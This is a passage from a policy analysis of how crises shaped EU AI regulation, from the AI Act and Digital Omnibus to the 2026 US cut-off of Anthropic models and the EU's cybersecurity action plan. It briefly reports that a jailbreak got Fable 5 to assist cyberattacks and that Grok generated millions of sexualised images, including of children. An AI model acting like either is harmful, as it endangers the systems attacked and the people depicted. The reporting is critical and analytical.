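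In the autumn of 2023 France, Germany and Italy threatened to block the whole Act because they wanted companies that build general-purpose AI models to follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. France had written the first Council text that imposed such duties. Since then, however, the French company Mistral had been founded to build these models, and the government now had a national champion to protect.

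The Commission had suggested a compromise in October, with light duties for every model and heavier ones for the most powerful. Negotiators agreed to this approach in December, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to Gstrein and colleagues. They largely exempted open-source models from the lighter duties. France still thought the computing threshold for the heavier duties was too low and the copyright rules too broad, and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted reports that France and Germany were seeking late amendments. France then backed down, and the governments' ambassadors approved the text unanimously.

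The duties meet the first two conditions, but the AI Office's resources remain uncertain and the five-year mark falls in August 2030. The duties survived an early test when the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but not these. ChatGPT led the EU to turn a question that governments had put off into duties written in the law itself, with an enforcer in Brussels. It also gave the Parliament enough reason to hold out for those duties against the three largest member states. It did not cause the AI Act or the idea of regulating general-purpose AI.

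### The US chip rule of January 2025

No EU law guaranteed access to advanced AI chips, nearly all of which are American designs. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Ten EU states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, were in the top tier and could buy almost freely. The other seventeen, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in the second tier and were each limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. Luxembourg and Greece were also in the second tier, although the EU had chosen them a month earlier to host AI computing centres.

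The Commission issued a statement of concern the same day and lobbied Washington. It did not use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows trade retaliation against foreign pressure, and it did not propose a law in response. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would hold back American innovation and offend the countries placed in the second tier.

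During those four months the EU announced more computing capacity. In February 2025 the Commission promised a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large centres for training AI models, and in January 2026 the Council amended the rules of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, so that it could support them. This gives an existing body a new task and money, which is more than added procedure. But the chip rule probably had little to do with these decisions. The EU had started building smaller "AI factories" in 2024, and the gigafactory plan followed huge American investment announcements. The new centres will also depend mostly on American chips, and in August 2025 the EU told Washington that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of them.

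The response to the rule itself therefore fails all four conditions, but it is a weak test of the theories because the shock ended before the EU had time to legislate. The pressure was also uneven, because the seventeen states in the second tier had a shared grievance while the ten in the first had little to lose.

### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force in the summer of 2024, and companies expected its duties on most high-risk systems to start in August 2026. Another bill, the AI Liability Directive, had been pending since September 2022. It would have helped people harmed by an AI system win damages, for example by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence.

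The alarm that followed grew over months. In a September 2024 report to the Commission, Mario Draghi, the former ECB president, blamed Europe's weak competitiveness on a shortage of investment and innovation, but also on the burden of regulation. According to *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), he put the EU's venture capital for AI at $8 billion in 2023, against $68 billion in the United States. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and threatened tariffs on countries that tax or fine American technology companies. In February his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that Europe should loosen its rules.

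The Commission listed the AI liability directive for withdrawal on the day of Vance's speech, but Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, attribute the withdrawal to a lack of support for the bill. They read it as a sign of "dissensus, not consensus", and say Brussels was already weary of regulation before the new US administration took office. Victims kept one route to compensation, because a revised directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

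The origins of the Digital Omnibus are better documented. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a leaked confidential note, traces the proposal to October 2024, when national leaders asked for action on Draghi's report and on a similar one by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. That was before Trump won the election, so American pressure cannot have started the process, though it may have sped it up. Official documents are poor evidence on this point because, as Mügge and Saari observe, European policymakers had every reason to deny giving in.

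The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final form of the Omnibus, gives a more practical reason for the delay, which is that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The duties on high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a year later than planned.

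Late standards can explain the postponement without any shock, but not the other changes, such as the weaker duty on companies to teach their staff about AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the original plan would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. Just over half of this came from dropping the training duty, which had applied since February 2025 and needed no standards. The alarm about competitiveness shows in these changes. The Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

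The Parliament and the Council trimmed the plan, keeping a softer training duty and restoring a simplified form of registration for systems that a company judges not to be high-risk. The Parliament also wanted to move all AI in regulated products, from lifts to medical devices, out of the Act's main rules and into the laws for each sector. According to the Council's note, such a radical change had no support among governments, and in the end only AI in machinery was moved.

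The postponement will have some permanent effects, because it gives companies more time to release products that may never have to comply. As long as its design does not change significantly, a high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates can generally stay there without meeting the new duties, and the company can keep selling units of the same model.

The four-part test covers new duties and powers, so it does not measure their postponement. But the Omnibus, though meant to lighten regulation, also meets part of the test because it gives the AI Office new power. The Office gets exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would otherwise have supervised many of these systems. The Parliament wanted to let them step in when the AI Office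 did not act, but the final law kept the Office's authority exclusive, with exceptions for some sectors. The Commission must now find the staff to use this power.

### Lobbying and party majorities

Some critics think industry lobbying can explain the loosening without any shock. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with position papers from technology companies and their associations. By its count, the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) sums up the comparison by saying that seven of the eight main changes closely match what the industry had asked for. Mukherjee and Meijer's Reuters report on the proposal, *Commission proposes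 delay to AI Act to 2027 amid 'digital Omnibus' proposal* (2025), ran under a headline saying that the delay came "after Big Tech pushback".

The comparison shows agreement but does not establish influence, because the Commission could have reached the same view from Draghi's report or from small firms. Much of the comparison also concerns a separate companion bill on data protection. The two campaign groups themselves attribute the change to the rules on automated decisions more to insurers than to technology companies.

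Industry did not get everything it asked for. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for the exact dates that now apply to high-risk systems, though these were already the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. It also wanted existing systems to have twelve months to start marking AI-generated content, but they got four. Telecoms companies wanted the high-risk rules to apply only a year after the standards were ready, however long that took, but the law sets fixed dates.

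The other half of this reading is that the European elections of June 2024 gave the centre-right and the parties to its right enough seats to pass laws without the centre-left. That could explain why Ursula von der Leyen's Commission, which proposed the AI Act in her first term, proposed to loosen it in her second. But the Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, so the Omnibus did not need the new majority. The right also did not get all it wanted. In *Nudifier ban adopted, but AI Omnibus falls short on simplification*, the right-wing ECR Group in the Parliament complained that the Omnibus offered limited relief and gave the Commission more power.

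Lobbying probably explains the content of particular clauses better than any shock does. It explains the timing less well, because companies had been asking for lighter rules since before the Act existed. Csernatoni notes that they and several governments had already won exceptions during the original negotiations. In 2024 and 2025, heads of government began to ask for lighter rules too, and the Act's deadlines were approaching without the standards needed to meet them. On the evidence so far, the missing standards contributed most to the delay. Draghi's report and pressure from Washington made it politically easy to add the other changes.

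### Grok and the ban on nudification apps

Around the turn of 2026, people were using Grok, the AI model built into Elon Musk's social network X, to digitally undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, about 20,000 of them showing children, according to Eunews.

EU law already covered part of this. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to deal with illegal content, and a 2024 directive on violence against women requires governments to criminalise producing and sharing such images without the person's consent by June 2027. The AI Act only required labels on deepfakes, from August 2026, and did not prohibit anyone from offering a tool that makes them.

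The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on AI nudification apps. On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the Parliament from several parties asked for one, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline to review the list of banned uses. It opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act and held that the conduct was already illegal. The outcome was still open, since the lead negotiators left a ban out of their first draft of the Parliament's position, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

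Centre-right and centre-left members of the European Parliament agreed on 11 March to ban non-consensual intimate deepfakes made with AI, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). Two days later the Council added bans of its own to its negotiating position. By April the Parliament and the Council had agreed on the substance and were discussing the wording. They reached the final deal on 7 May, "in the wake of the Grok scandal", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

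Of the four cases, the Grok scandal is the clearest example of cause and effect. Neither the Commission nor any government had put a ban on such apps in the bill before January, and both the Parliament and the Council had done so within about ten weeks of the scandal. Apps of this kind had existed for years, and the overdue review might eventually have led to a ban without the scandal. The regulation never names Grok, but its preamble refers to the "widespread use" of such systems since 2024 and an "urgent need" for an explicit prohibition.

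The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It forbids companies to market a system meant to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it, such as filters or training the model to refuse. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

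Grok runs on its owner's model inside a very large platform, so under the Omnibus its supervision should fall to the AI Office. The ban therefore meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the budget, because under the regulation the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff, but no number is set. The fourth cannot be judged before December 2031.

Governments gave up very little by agreeing to the ban. It costs them almost nothing, no important European company depends on selling the banned tools, and hardly any voter would defend them. Like the passenger records directive, the ban sets a rule without transferring money.

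### Why an open bill matters

Both shocks that led to stricter rules struck while the EU had a suitable bill on the table.

| Shock | Relevant bill already open? | Time until a new law was in force | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes, the AI Act | 20 months | Stricter |
| US chip rule, January 2025 | No | No law | None |
| Competitiveness alarm, from September 2024 | No, the Commission had to propose one | 22 months | Mostly looser |
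| Grok images, January 2026 | Yes, the Digital Omnibus | 7 months | Stricter |

An open bill matters because only the Commission can propose a law, but the Parliament and the Council can both amend one. In January 2026 the Commission held that existing rules already covered Grok, and it had no ban ready. Because the Omnibus was open, members of the Parliament could write the ban themselves as an amendment. Otherwise they could have done little more than ask for a proposal and wait.

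The Omnibus also had to pass before 2 August 2026. Otherwise the high-risk duties would have started without the standards, which almost nobody in the Council wanted. Governments that cared mainly about delaying those duties had good reason not to hold up the bill over an amendment that few opposed.

An amendment has to relate to the bill it joins. The Omnibus was about problems in applying the AI Act, so its preamble justifies the ban partly on the ground that the ban clarifies companies' obligations and so addresses "implementation challenges". This justification would be odd in a law written to deal with sexual abuse.

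The liability directive is the best evidence that a shock may not change the law even when a relevant bill is already under negotiation. The Commission had proposed it two months before ChatGPT appeared, and it dealt with harm caused by AI, but it never became law. Few governments wanted it, and no deadline forced them to decide. The alarm over competitiveness shows that such a bill is not always necessary, since the Commission proposed the Omnibus from scratch. The proposal came thirteen months after the leaders requested it, and the alarm lasted long enough to allow this.

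Four cases are too few to show how much an open bill matters. The only shock that produced no law was also the shortest, so the lack of an open bill and the early end of the pressure explain the result equally well. EU bills on AI have also been open for most of the time since April 2021, so any shock was likely to coincide with one. The passenger records directive makes the pattern a little more credible. It was also a long-stalled bill that passed soon after an attack, in a different field and under different governments.

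### Shocks that loosen rules

Much of the research on crises is about whether they lead to more or less integration. The AI cases show that a shock can also change how strict the common rules are while leaving the power to make them in Brussels. Scandals such as the one over Grok make a missing rule look harmful, while alarm about the economy makes existing rules look like a burden. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on what leaders are worried about that year.

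The two can even appear in one law. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties and banned nudification apps, and many of the same members voted for both. The two measures were linked by more than timing. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the deal in its headline as both a boost to innovation and a protection for citizens, and the ban gave members uneasy about the delay a reason to vote for the package. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release after the final vote in June, quotes Michael McNamara, one of the two lead negotiators, on both the extra time for companies and the ban that the Parliament had fought for.

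A government that wanted to lift the ban on nudification apps would find no allies, but the high-risk duties could be postponed again in 2027 on the same grounds if the standards are late again. Another delay would need another law, because the Omnibus removed the Commission's original link between the start date and the readiness of the standards.

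## What the EU did after the US cut off AI models in June 2026

The order of 12 June came too late to affect the Digital Omnibus, because negotiators had already settled its text. A more relevant bill, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), was still at an early stage, since the Commission had proposed it only nine days before the order. European officials had also already spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. So part of what looks like a response to the order began before it.

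### Europe asks for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. Anthropic gave access only to about 200 organisations, including the US government, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their systems before attackers found them.

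No EU institution was among those given access to Mythos. The Next Web (2026) reports that euro-area finance ministers, the ECB and several governments demanded access after learning that the model had found weaknesses in systems that European banks and public bodies use every day. In May, 30 members of the Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to ask for the same thing. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

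OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, gave the Commission access to one of its new models at about the same time. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman used the occasion to pressure Anthropic. He said that once the AI Office could enforce the AI Act in August, the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos if needed.

Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. That weekend, the company told the Commission it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June. But the EU first had to set up a secure way to use Mythos, and the two sides had not agreed on terms. In Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers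 ENISA access to its Mythos model*, an ENISA source said access "has not yet been confirmed".

### A cloud bill nine days before the order

On 3 June the Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package, a set of measures on semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software. CADA is the package's main law on AI and the cloud. The Commission wants it to solve the EU's shortage of data centres and its dependence on foreign companies for cloud and AI services. By the Commission's figures, European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15%, while three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%.

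BILL (2026), a legislative tracker, lists the bill's main duties. Member states would have to designate zones where data centres can go ahead faster, and each set up a single office to inform developers. The bill would define four levels of assurance for "sovereign" cloud services, which either the provider or an independent auditor would assess. Public authorities would have to require a minimum level when they buy cloud services, and consider how much value a cloud or AI contract adds in the EU. The Commission would also get wider powers to buy on behalf of others.

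If CADA passes, all of this would be binding, so it could meet the first condition of the four-part test. But the June order can't have caused the proposal. Mario Draghi recommended such a law in 2024 (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026), and the public consultation began in April 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Access to cloud and data markets across the EU and the US*). The Commission then delayed the proposal several times.

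CADA also probably would not have helped much in June. The bill mainly affects where Europeans store data and run software. The US government cut off two models, and an American company has to obey such an order even if it runs the model in a data centre in Frankfurt. CADA would help only indirectly, by making it easier to train and run European or open models that no foreign government can withdraw.

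### From the order to its withdrawal

In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards, and kept Mythos 5, a newer version of the restricted model, for selected partners. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued its order, which covered even foreign nationals living in the United States. The department has not published the order. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, traces the order to a "jailbreak", a way of wording prompts that gets a model past its safety filters. Researchers had shown that Fable 5 could help with cyberattacks once jailbroken. The shutdown became worldwide because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

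As of 19 June, some early testers still had the April preview despite the cut-off, including the American security company Dragos and the American network equipment maker Cisco (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA had no access to any version.

The Commission first responded on 14 June, warning that US export controls "should not be discriminatory". Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for European control over AI. Within a week, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

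The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, days after the order. They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models but did not agree on a scheme. European leaders avoided a public confrontation. At a working lunch, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked the governments for a US-led international coalition that would set binding safety rules and agree on who may use advanced models.

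In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies and reduce their dependence on China. France dropped its objections after Washington gave informal assurances that members would not have to copy US controls on chip exports. The assurances mattered for ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, says that when Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, which he did not get, even informally.

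The EU signed a supply-chain agreement with the government that was blocking its access to two models, without any assurance that it would not lose access again. That weakens the view that the order made Brussels bolder. Signing may still have been sensible, since it gave the EU a seat in a forum where it can raise the issue of access, and refusing would not have restored the models.

By 27 June the US government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations. It lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards and tests. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with extra filters, but Mythos 5 went back only to a limited group, so most Europeans got back only Fable 5. Anthropic later reported that every model it had tested could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. The US government also temporarily restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

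### The Action Plan of 7 July

A week after the order ended, the Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan is a policy paper with no legal force, and Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would come with it, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Of the plan's nine key actions, the three that matter most here concern access to foreign models and the means to test them.

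The first is a "European Blueprint for structured access", which the Commission and ENISA are to write by the end of 2026. Companies such as Anthropic decide for themselves who may use a model with strong hacking abilities, and the Commission complains that they often do not explain their criteria. The blueprint would suggest criteria for different kinds of users, such as public authorities, operators of power grids and security researchers. It would also set out how to identify them, what security they need and how they could apply. Companies would be asked to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, but the plan says the blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers".

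The blueprint should also contain contingency measures for cases in which a company or a "third-country authority" restricts or withdraws access. This is the clearest sign of the June order's influence on the plan. The plan does not specify the measures. They could help a hospital or a grid operator switch quickly to another model, but, like the AI Act's powers, they could not keep a foreign model running.

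The plan adds that the Commission and member states will "explore" joint procurement of access to advanced models. A large joint contract could give Europe more bargaining power with a supplier. The EU's vaccine purchases are a precedent, but an American company would still control an AI model on its servers after the purchase, unlike a seller whose vaccines had already been delivered.

The next action is a secure testing platform, also due by the end of 2026. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, would run it. Organisations could use it to test AI on tasks such as finding and repairing flaws without risking real systems. They would bring their own access keys and tools and pay their own costs. Organisations without access to a model could not test it there, so the platform's value depends partly on the blueprint.

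The third action is an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, planned for 2027. Most of the third-party bodies that examine new models before release are based outside the EU, and the Commission wants European ones. It plans a call for proposals to set up a body that must cover cybersecurity. The body could not certify that a model complies with the AI Act, but its findings could have legal consequences. Companies that follow the code of practice for general-purpose models have to use independent evaluators and send the results to the AI Office, which can fine companies that break the Act. The evaluation capacity is therefore more likely to last than the other two actions, because existing law creates a need for it.

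The remaining actions include guidance on AI-driven attacks, a campaign to repair critical open-source software, a competition for tools that fix flaws automatically, and training for security staff. Another action would let European security teams run advanced models on the EU's own supercomputers. If those models have openly published weights, no foreign authority could switch them off, so this action may protect the EU from a future cut-off better than the blueprint would. However, the best open models are some months behind the leading American ones.

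### How much the order explains

The plan appeared only 25 days after the order and sets deadlines for several agencies, so officials had probably begun work on it before the order. It mainly covers the risks and benefits of models like Mythos, which had worried European authorities since April. The complaint about unclear access criteria also predates the order, because Anthropic had already been choosing its Glasswing partners for two months. The order probably made the plan more urgent and led to the contingency clause.

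Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that critics saw the plan as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork. This is fair in that the plan contains no new powers, but less fair to the evaluation capacity, which would do technical work that few European organisations can do now. Whether that capacity becomes more than a research project depends on its budget, and the plan gives no figure.

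The plan names little funding, and most of it is not new. The Commission counts €200 million from two existing programmes for AI and cybersecurity research up to the end of 2027. It also planned to let the EIC Fund, a public investment fund, invest in cyber and AI companies by the end of 2026, as part of €100 million meant for defence technology. The Commission estimates that a European frontier AI industry would need hundreds of billions of euros, most of it private.

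To attract that money, the Commission wants a new European fund that would take large stakes in technology companies alongside private investors. It began consulting governments about it on 3 June, before the order, and in July the fund was still a proposal without an agreed size. The Commission has also given a consortium called EUROPA time on EU supercomputers to build an open-source model in all 24 official languages, and it is working with France and Germany on a separate research effort. These are practical steps, but they are much smaller than the American companies' spending. Meta alone expected to invest about $125 billion in 2026.

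### When ENISA got the model

Sources disagree about when the EU gained access to Mythos. The CEPS commentary of 17 June listed ENISA among the organisations with access. Two days later, Constantin wrote that the order had cut ENISA off, which implies that it had access before. In July, Bertuzzi reported that ENISA had gained restricted access through Glasswing.

ENISA probably first got working access in September. In early June its own officials said they did not yet have active access. On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Bertuzzi's own report that day, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), also treats this as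 the start of ENISA's access. The earlier reports probably mistook Anthropic's offer for working access.

The US order may have delayed the handover of Mythos 5 to ENISA, but it was in force for only 18 days, and ENISA waited ten weeks after it ended. The two sides still had to agree on security arrangements, which probably took most of the time. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sooner, about a week after its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Techzine reports that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing.

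ENISA got Mythos 5 by agreement, five weeks after the AI Office's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect. The Next Web describes ENISA's tests as one of the first examples of the Act at work, but ENISA does not enforce those rules. The AI Office's powers may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, and the spokesman's remark in the spring shows that the Commission meant to use them as leverage. The Commission has not revealed whether they made a difference. If they did, the decisive pressure came from a law passed in 2024, well before the order.

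### The position in December 2026

The blueprint and the testing platform are due by the end of December, so neither is late yet. In early December it was still unclear whether either was ready. The evaluation capacity is not due until 2027.

CADA is still going through the ordinary legislative procedure. On 11 November the Parliament presented a report on the bill, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later the Parliament's research service listed the bill as legislation in progress, so the Parliament and the Council had not agreed on a final text. Several European companies and associations support the bill. Opponents, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory because it could shut them out of public contracts.

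The Parliament's report came a little over five months after the proposal, whereas its lead negotiators on the AI Act took about a year to produce a first draft. The US order may have sped this up, but leaders were already asking for digital sovereignty before June, and a bill about data centres is simpler than one that classifies every use of AI. Clearer evidence of the order's influence would be an amendment on the withdrawal of foreign models, or a government that drops its opposition and cites the cutoff as the reason.

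The table sorts the measures by how they relate to the order. "New" means the measure first appeared after 12 June, which does not prove that the order caused it.

| Measure | Relation to the June order | Binding? | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's enforcement powers, from 2 August | Predated it | Yes | Yes, with a team of 36 at the start |
| CADA | Predated it | Only if adopted | Not before adoption |
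| Fund for large technology investments | Predated it | No, under consultation | Not yet |
| Research on AI and cybersecurity | Predated it | No | €200 million up to 2027 |
| ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | Predated it as an offer, took effect in September | No, the company agreed to it | No separate sum known |
| Pax Silica membership | Signed during it, after earlier French objections | No, a political declaration | No sum known |
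| Blueprint for structured access | Probably sped up by it | No | No sum named |
| Contingency measures in the blueprint | New | No | No sum named |
| Joint purchase of model access | New, only under study | No | No |
| Testing platform | New, though Mythos explains it better | No | Participants pay their own costs |
| Evaluation capacity | New, with roots in the AI Act | No | A call is planned, no sum named |

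The only binding measure in force and the only sizeable sum of money both predate the order. By the four-part test, the EU has so far responded to the order only by adding procedure. That may change, since most laws take longer than six months to pass and the items in the last two rows could still lead to something more substantial.

### How commentators read the episode

Commentators disagree about what the order revealed, and so about whether a weak response matters. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), published a week later, treated the order as a possible wake-up call but expected little immediate harm. It argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5, that open models were only months behind, and that Washington would probably restore access soon, partly because the order also covered foreign researchers inside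 American AI companies. Washington lifted the order eleven days after the article was published.

The article's case is about the longer term. A gradual loss of access might never have seemed urgent, but a sudden one shows every government that the US executive can withdraw a model overnight. The article therefore argues that Europe should build data centres that American companies need. Computing power is so scarce that in May Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for capacity. If American companies depended on European data centres and customers, both they and Washington would have more reason to oppose a cut-off. The article also recommends that Europe cooperate with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, which supply parts of the AI industry that the United States lacks.

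The article partly acknowledges a weakness in this reading. The shock was easy to forget for the same reasons it was harmless. Companies could switch to another model within days, so few of them had a reason to lobby for an expensive alternative. The conditions for lasting change drawn from older crises were also missing, since the costs were temporary and governments had an inexpensive alternative.

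The evidence of a longer effect at national level is weak. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, and Germany's domestic intelligence service also changed supplier. The German Marshall Fund connects these decisions with the wider push for European technology, but the order is unlikely to have caused either, because changing a contract of this kind usually takes months of preparation.

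Reiners thinks Europe's fear of an American "kill switch" is overblown. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, he describes the order as a hasty reaction to the jailbreak that used the only legal tool at hand, export controls. He argues that a government trying to coerce its allies would have less damaging ways to do it than telling its most successful companies to stop serving customers. He adds that the fear is harmful because it turns Europeans away from the American technology that Washington wants them to adopt instead of China's. He recommends that Washington guarantee access.

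Reiners's account of the motive is well supported. The order also hit American users, and it threatened Anthropic's own research by covering its foreign staff. But when access returned, American organisations got it first, as one would expect from a government that cares most about its own security, even if it meant no harm to anyone else. That priority worries Europeans, because a bank in Milan that loses a security tool is less secure whatever Washington intended. Reiners reports that the EU asked for guarantees and received none. His claim that US controls on advanced models have only tightened since the G7 is harder to accept, because Washington withdrew its restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI.

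Others blame Europe's own tools, arguing that Brussels responds to every technology problem with audits, fines and transparency rules that work only on companies Europe can do without. Ireland's data regulator, for example, has fined Meta and TikTok billions of euros, and the companies are still fighting those fines in court. These critics want the EU to build its own industry first, with CADA at the centre, and then rely on rules that change products directly, as it did by requiring a common charger for phones.

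The argument is right that no fine could have restored Fable 5, but it confuses two problems. Meta and TikTok resist European rules, whereas Anthropic broke none in June. It obeyed the US government, and better enforcement in Europe would not have changed that. European regulation has also sometimes changed what companies do. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on dominant platforms, has forced Apple to change how its app store works. The case for building capacity does not depend on the claim that regulation has failed.

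Grimm makes the sharpest criticism of building in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, a post written with a colleague for the blog Silicon Continent. They also argue that the administration used export controls because they were the easiest way to shut the model down for everyone. They then argue against a protectionist response, on the grounds that Europeans have gained a great deal from decades of depending on American software and that poor countries have historically caught up by importing foreign technology. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico tried to replace imports and fell behind for much of the twentieth century, while Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich through foreign trade.

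Grimm and his co-author also doubt that a European champion could succeed. Meta spends more on chips than Germany does on defence and still trails the leading AI companies. Mistral's revenue is less than 1% of Anthropic's. In 2005 France and Germany tried to build a rival to Google, called Quaero, but it and a German offshoot had both closed by 2013. If the best model earns nearly all the profit, a European latecomer would need billions every year with little income. They admit that this may change if progress slows, because followers could then catch up.

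For the same reason, they oppose "Buy European" rules that would leave public bodies with worse models and weaker security. CADA is milder, because for AI contracts it would require authorities only to consider European added value. Its effect depends largely on what "consider" means in the final text. One reader objected in a reply to the post that supporters of sovereignty do not want to shut out American technology, and only want Europe to own some of the assets as well. The Commission's plan is close to that position, since it seeks both better access to American models and money for European ones.

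AI Frontiers and Grimm agree that being a large customer gives Europe some protection. Both cite Nvidia, which won back permission to sell advanced chips to China because the market was so valuable. But AI Frontiers also warns that deeper dependence makes any cut-off more harmful. Both claims can be true, because buying power helps reverse a cut-off but does little to prevent one. The June cut-off was reversed after 18 days, which was tolerable while few hospitals, banks or ministries relied on Fable 5.

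They also differ over who should act. The Commission wants large projects at EU level, while Grimm and his colleague would rather each government used its existing powers over planning, energy prices and taxes. They think that bringing in 27 governments could weaken Europe in a dispute with Washington, because eastern countries need American troops for defence and might give way. Some European data centre companies told Grimm and his colleague that they would not build on a large scale without subsidies, partly because electricity is so expensive. CADA's acceleration zones could shorten the wait for permits, but they would not lower the price of power.

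## Which future AI shocks would change EU rules?

A longer or more harmful shock than the June order might push the EU further. No government has yet cut Europe off from AI for long, so the closest evidence comes from disruptions to other supplies. Russia's gas cut-off in 2022 led to common rules but little joint funding. Disputes over chips and the minerals used to make them are closer to AI, which depends on both.

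### The chip shortage and the 2023 Chips Act

During the pandemic, chip factories could not keep up with demand. The shortage cut German car production to 1975 levels, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). The Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, and it took effect in September 2023.

The act supports research, makes it easier for governments to subsidise new kinds of chip plant and sets out how the EU responds to shortages. National officials and the Commission monitor supply through a new European Semiconductor Board. If a shortage threatens critical sectors such as health or defence, the Council can activate a "crisis stage" on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission can then demand information from chip companies, buy chips on behalf of governments and order certain subsidised plants to serve critical customers first.

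That last power cannot take effect before 2028, because the plants it covers are still being built or expanded. Even then, a plant would need time to requalify its production lines, since similar chips are often not interchangeable. Before the act passed, the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung warned that such tools could not secure supply once a crisis had started, and that governments should focus on prevention.

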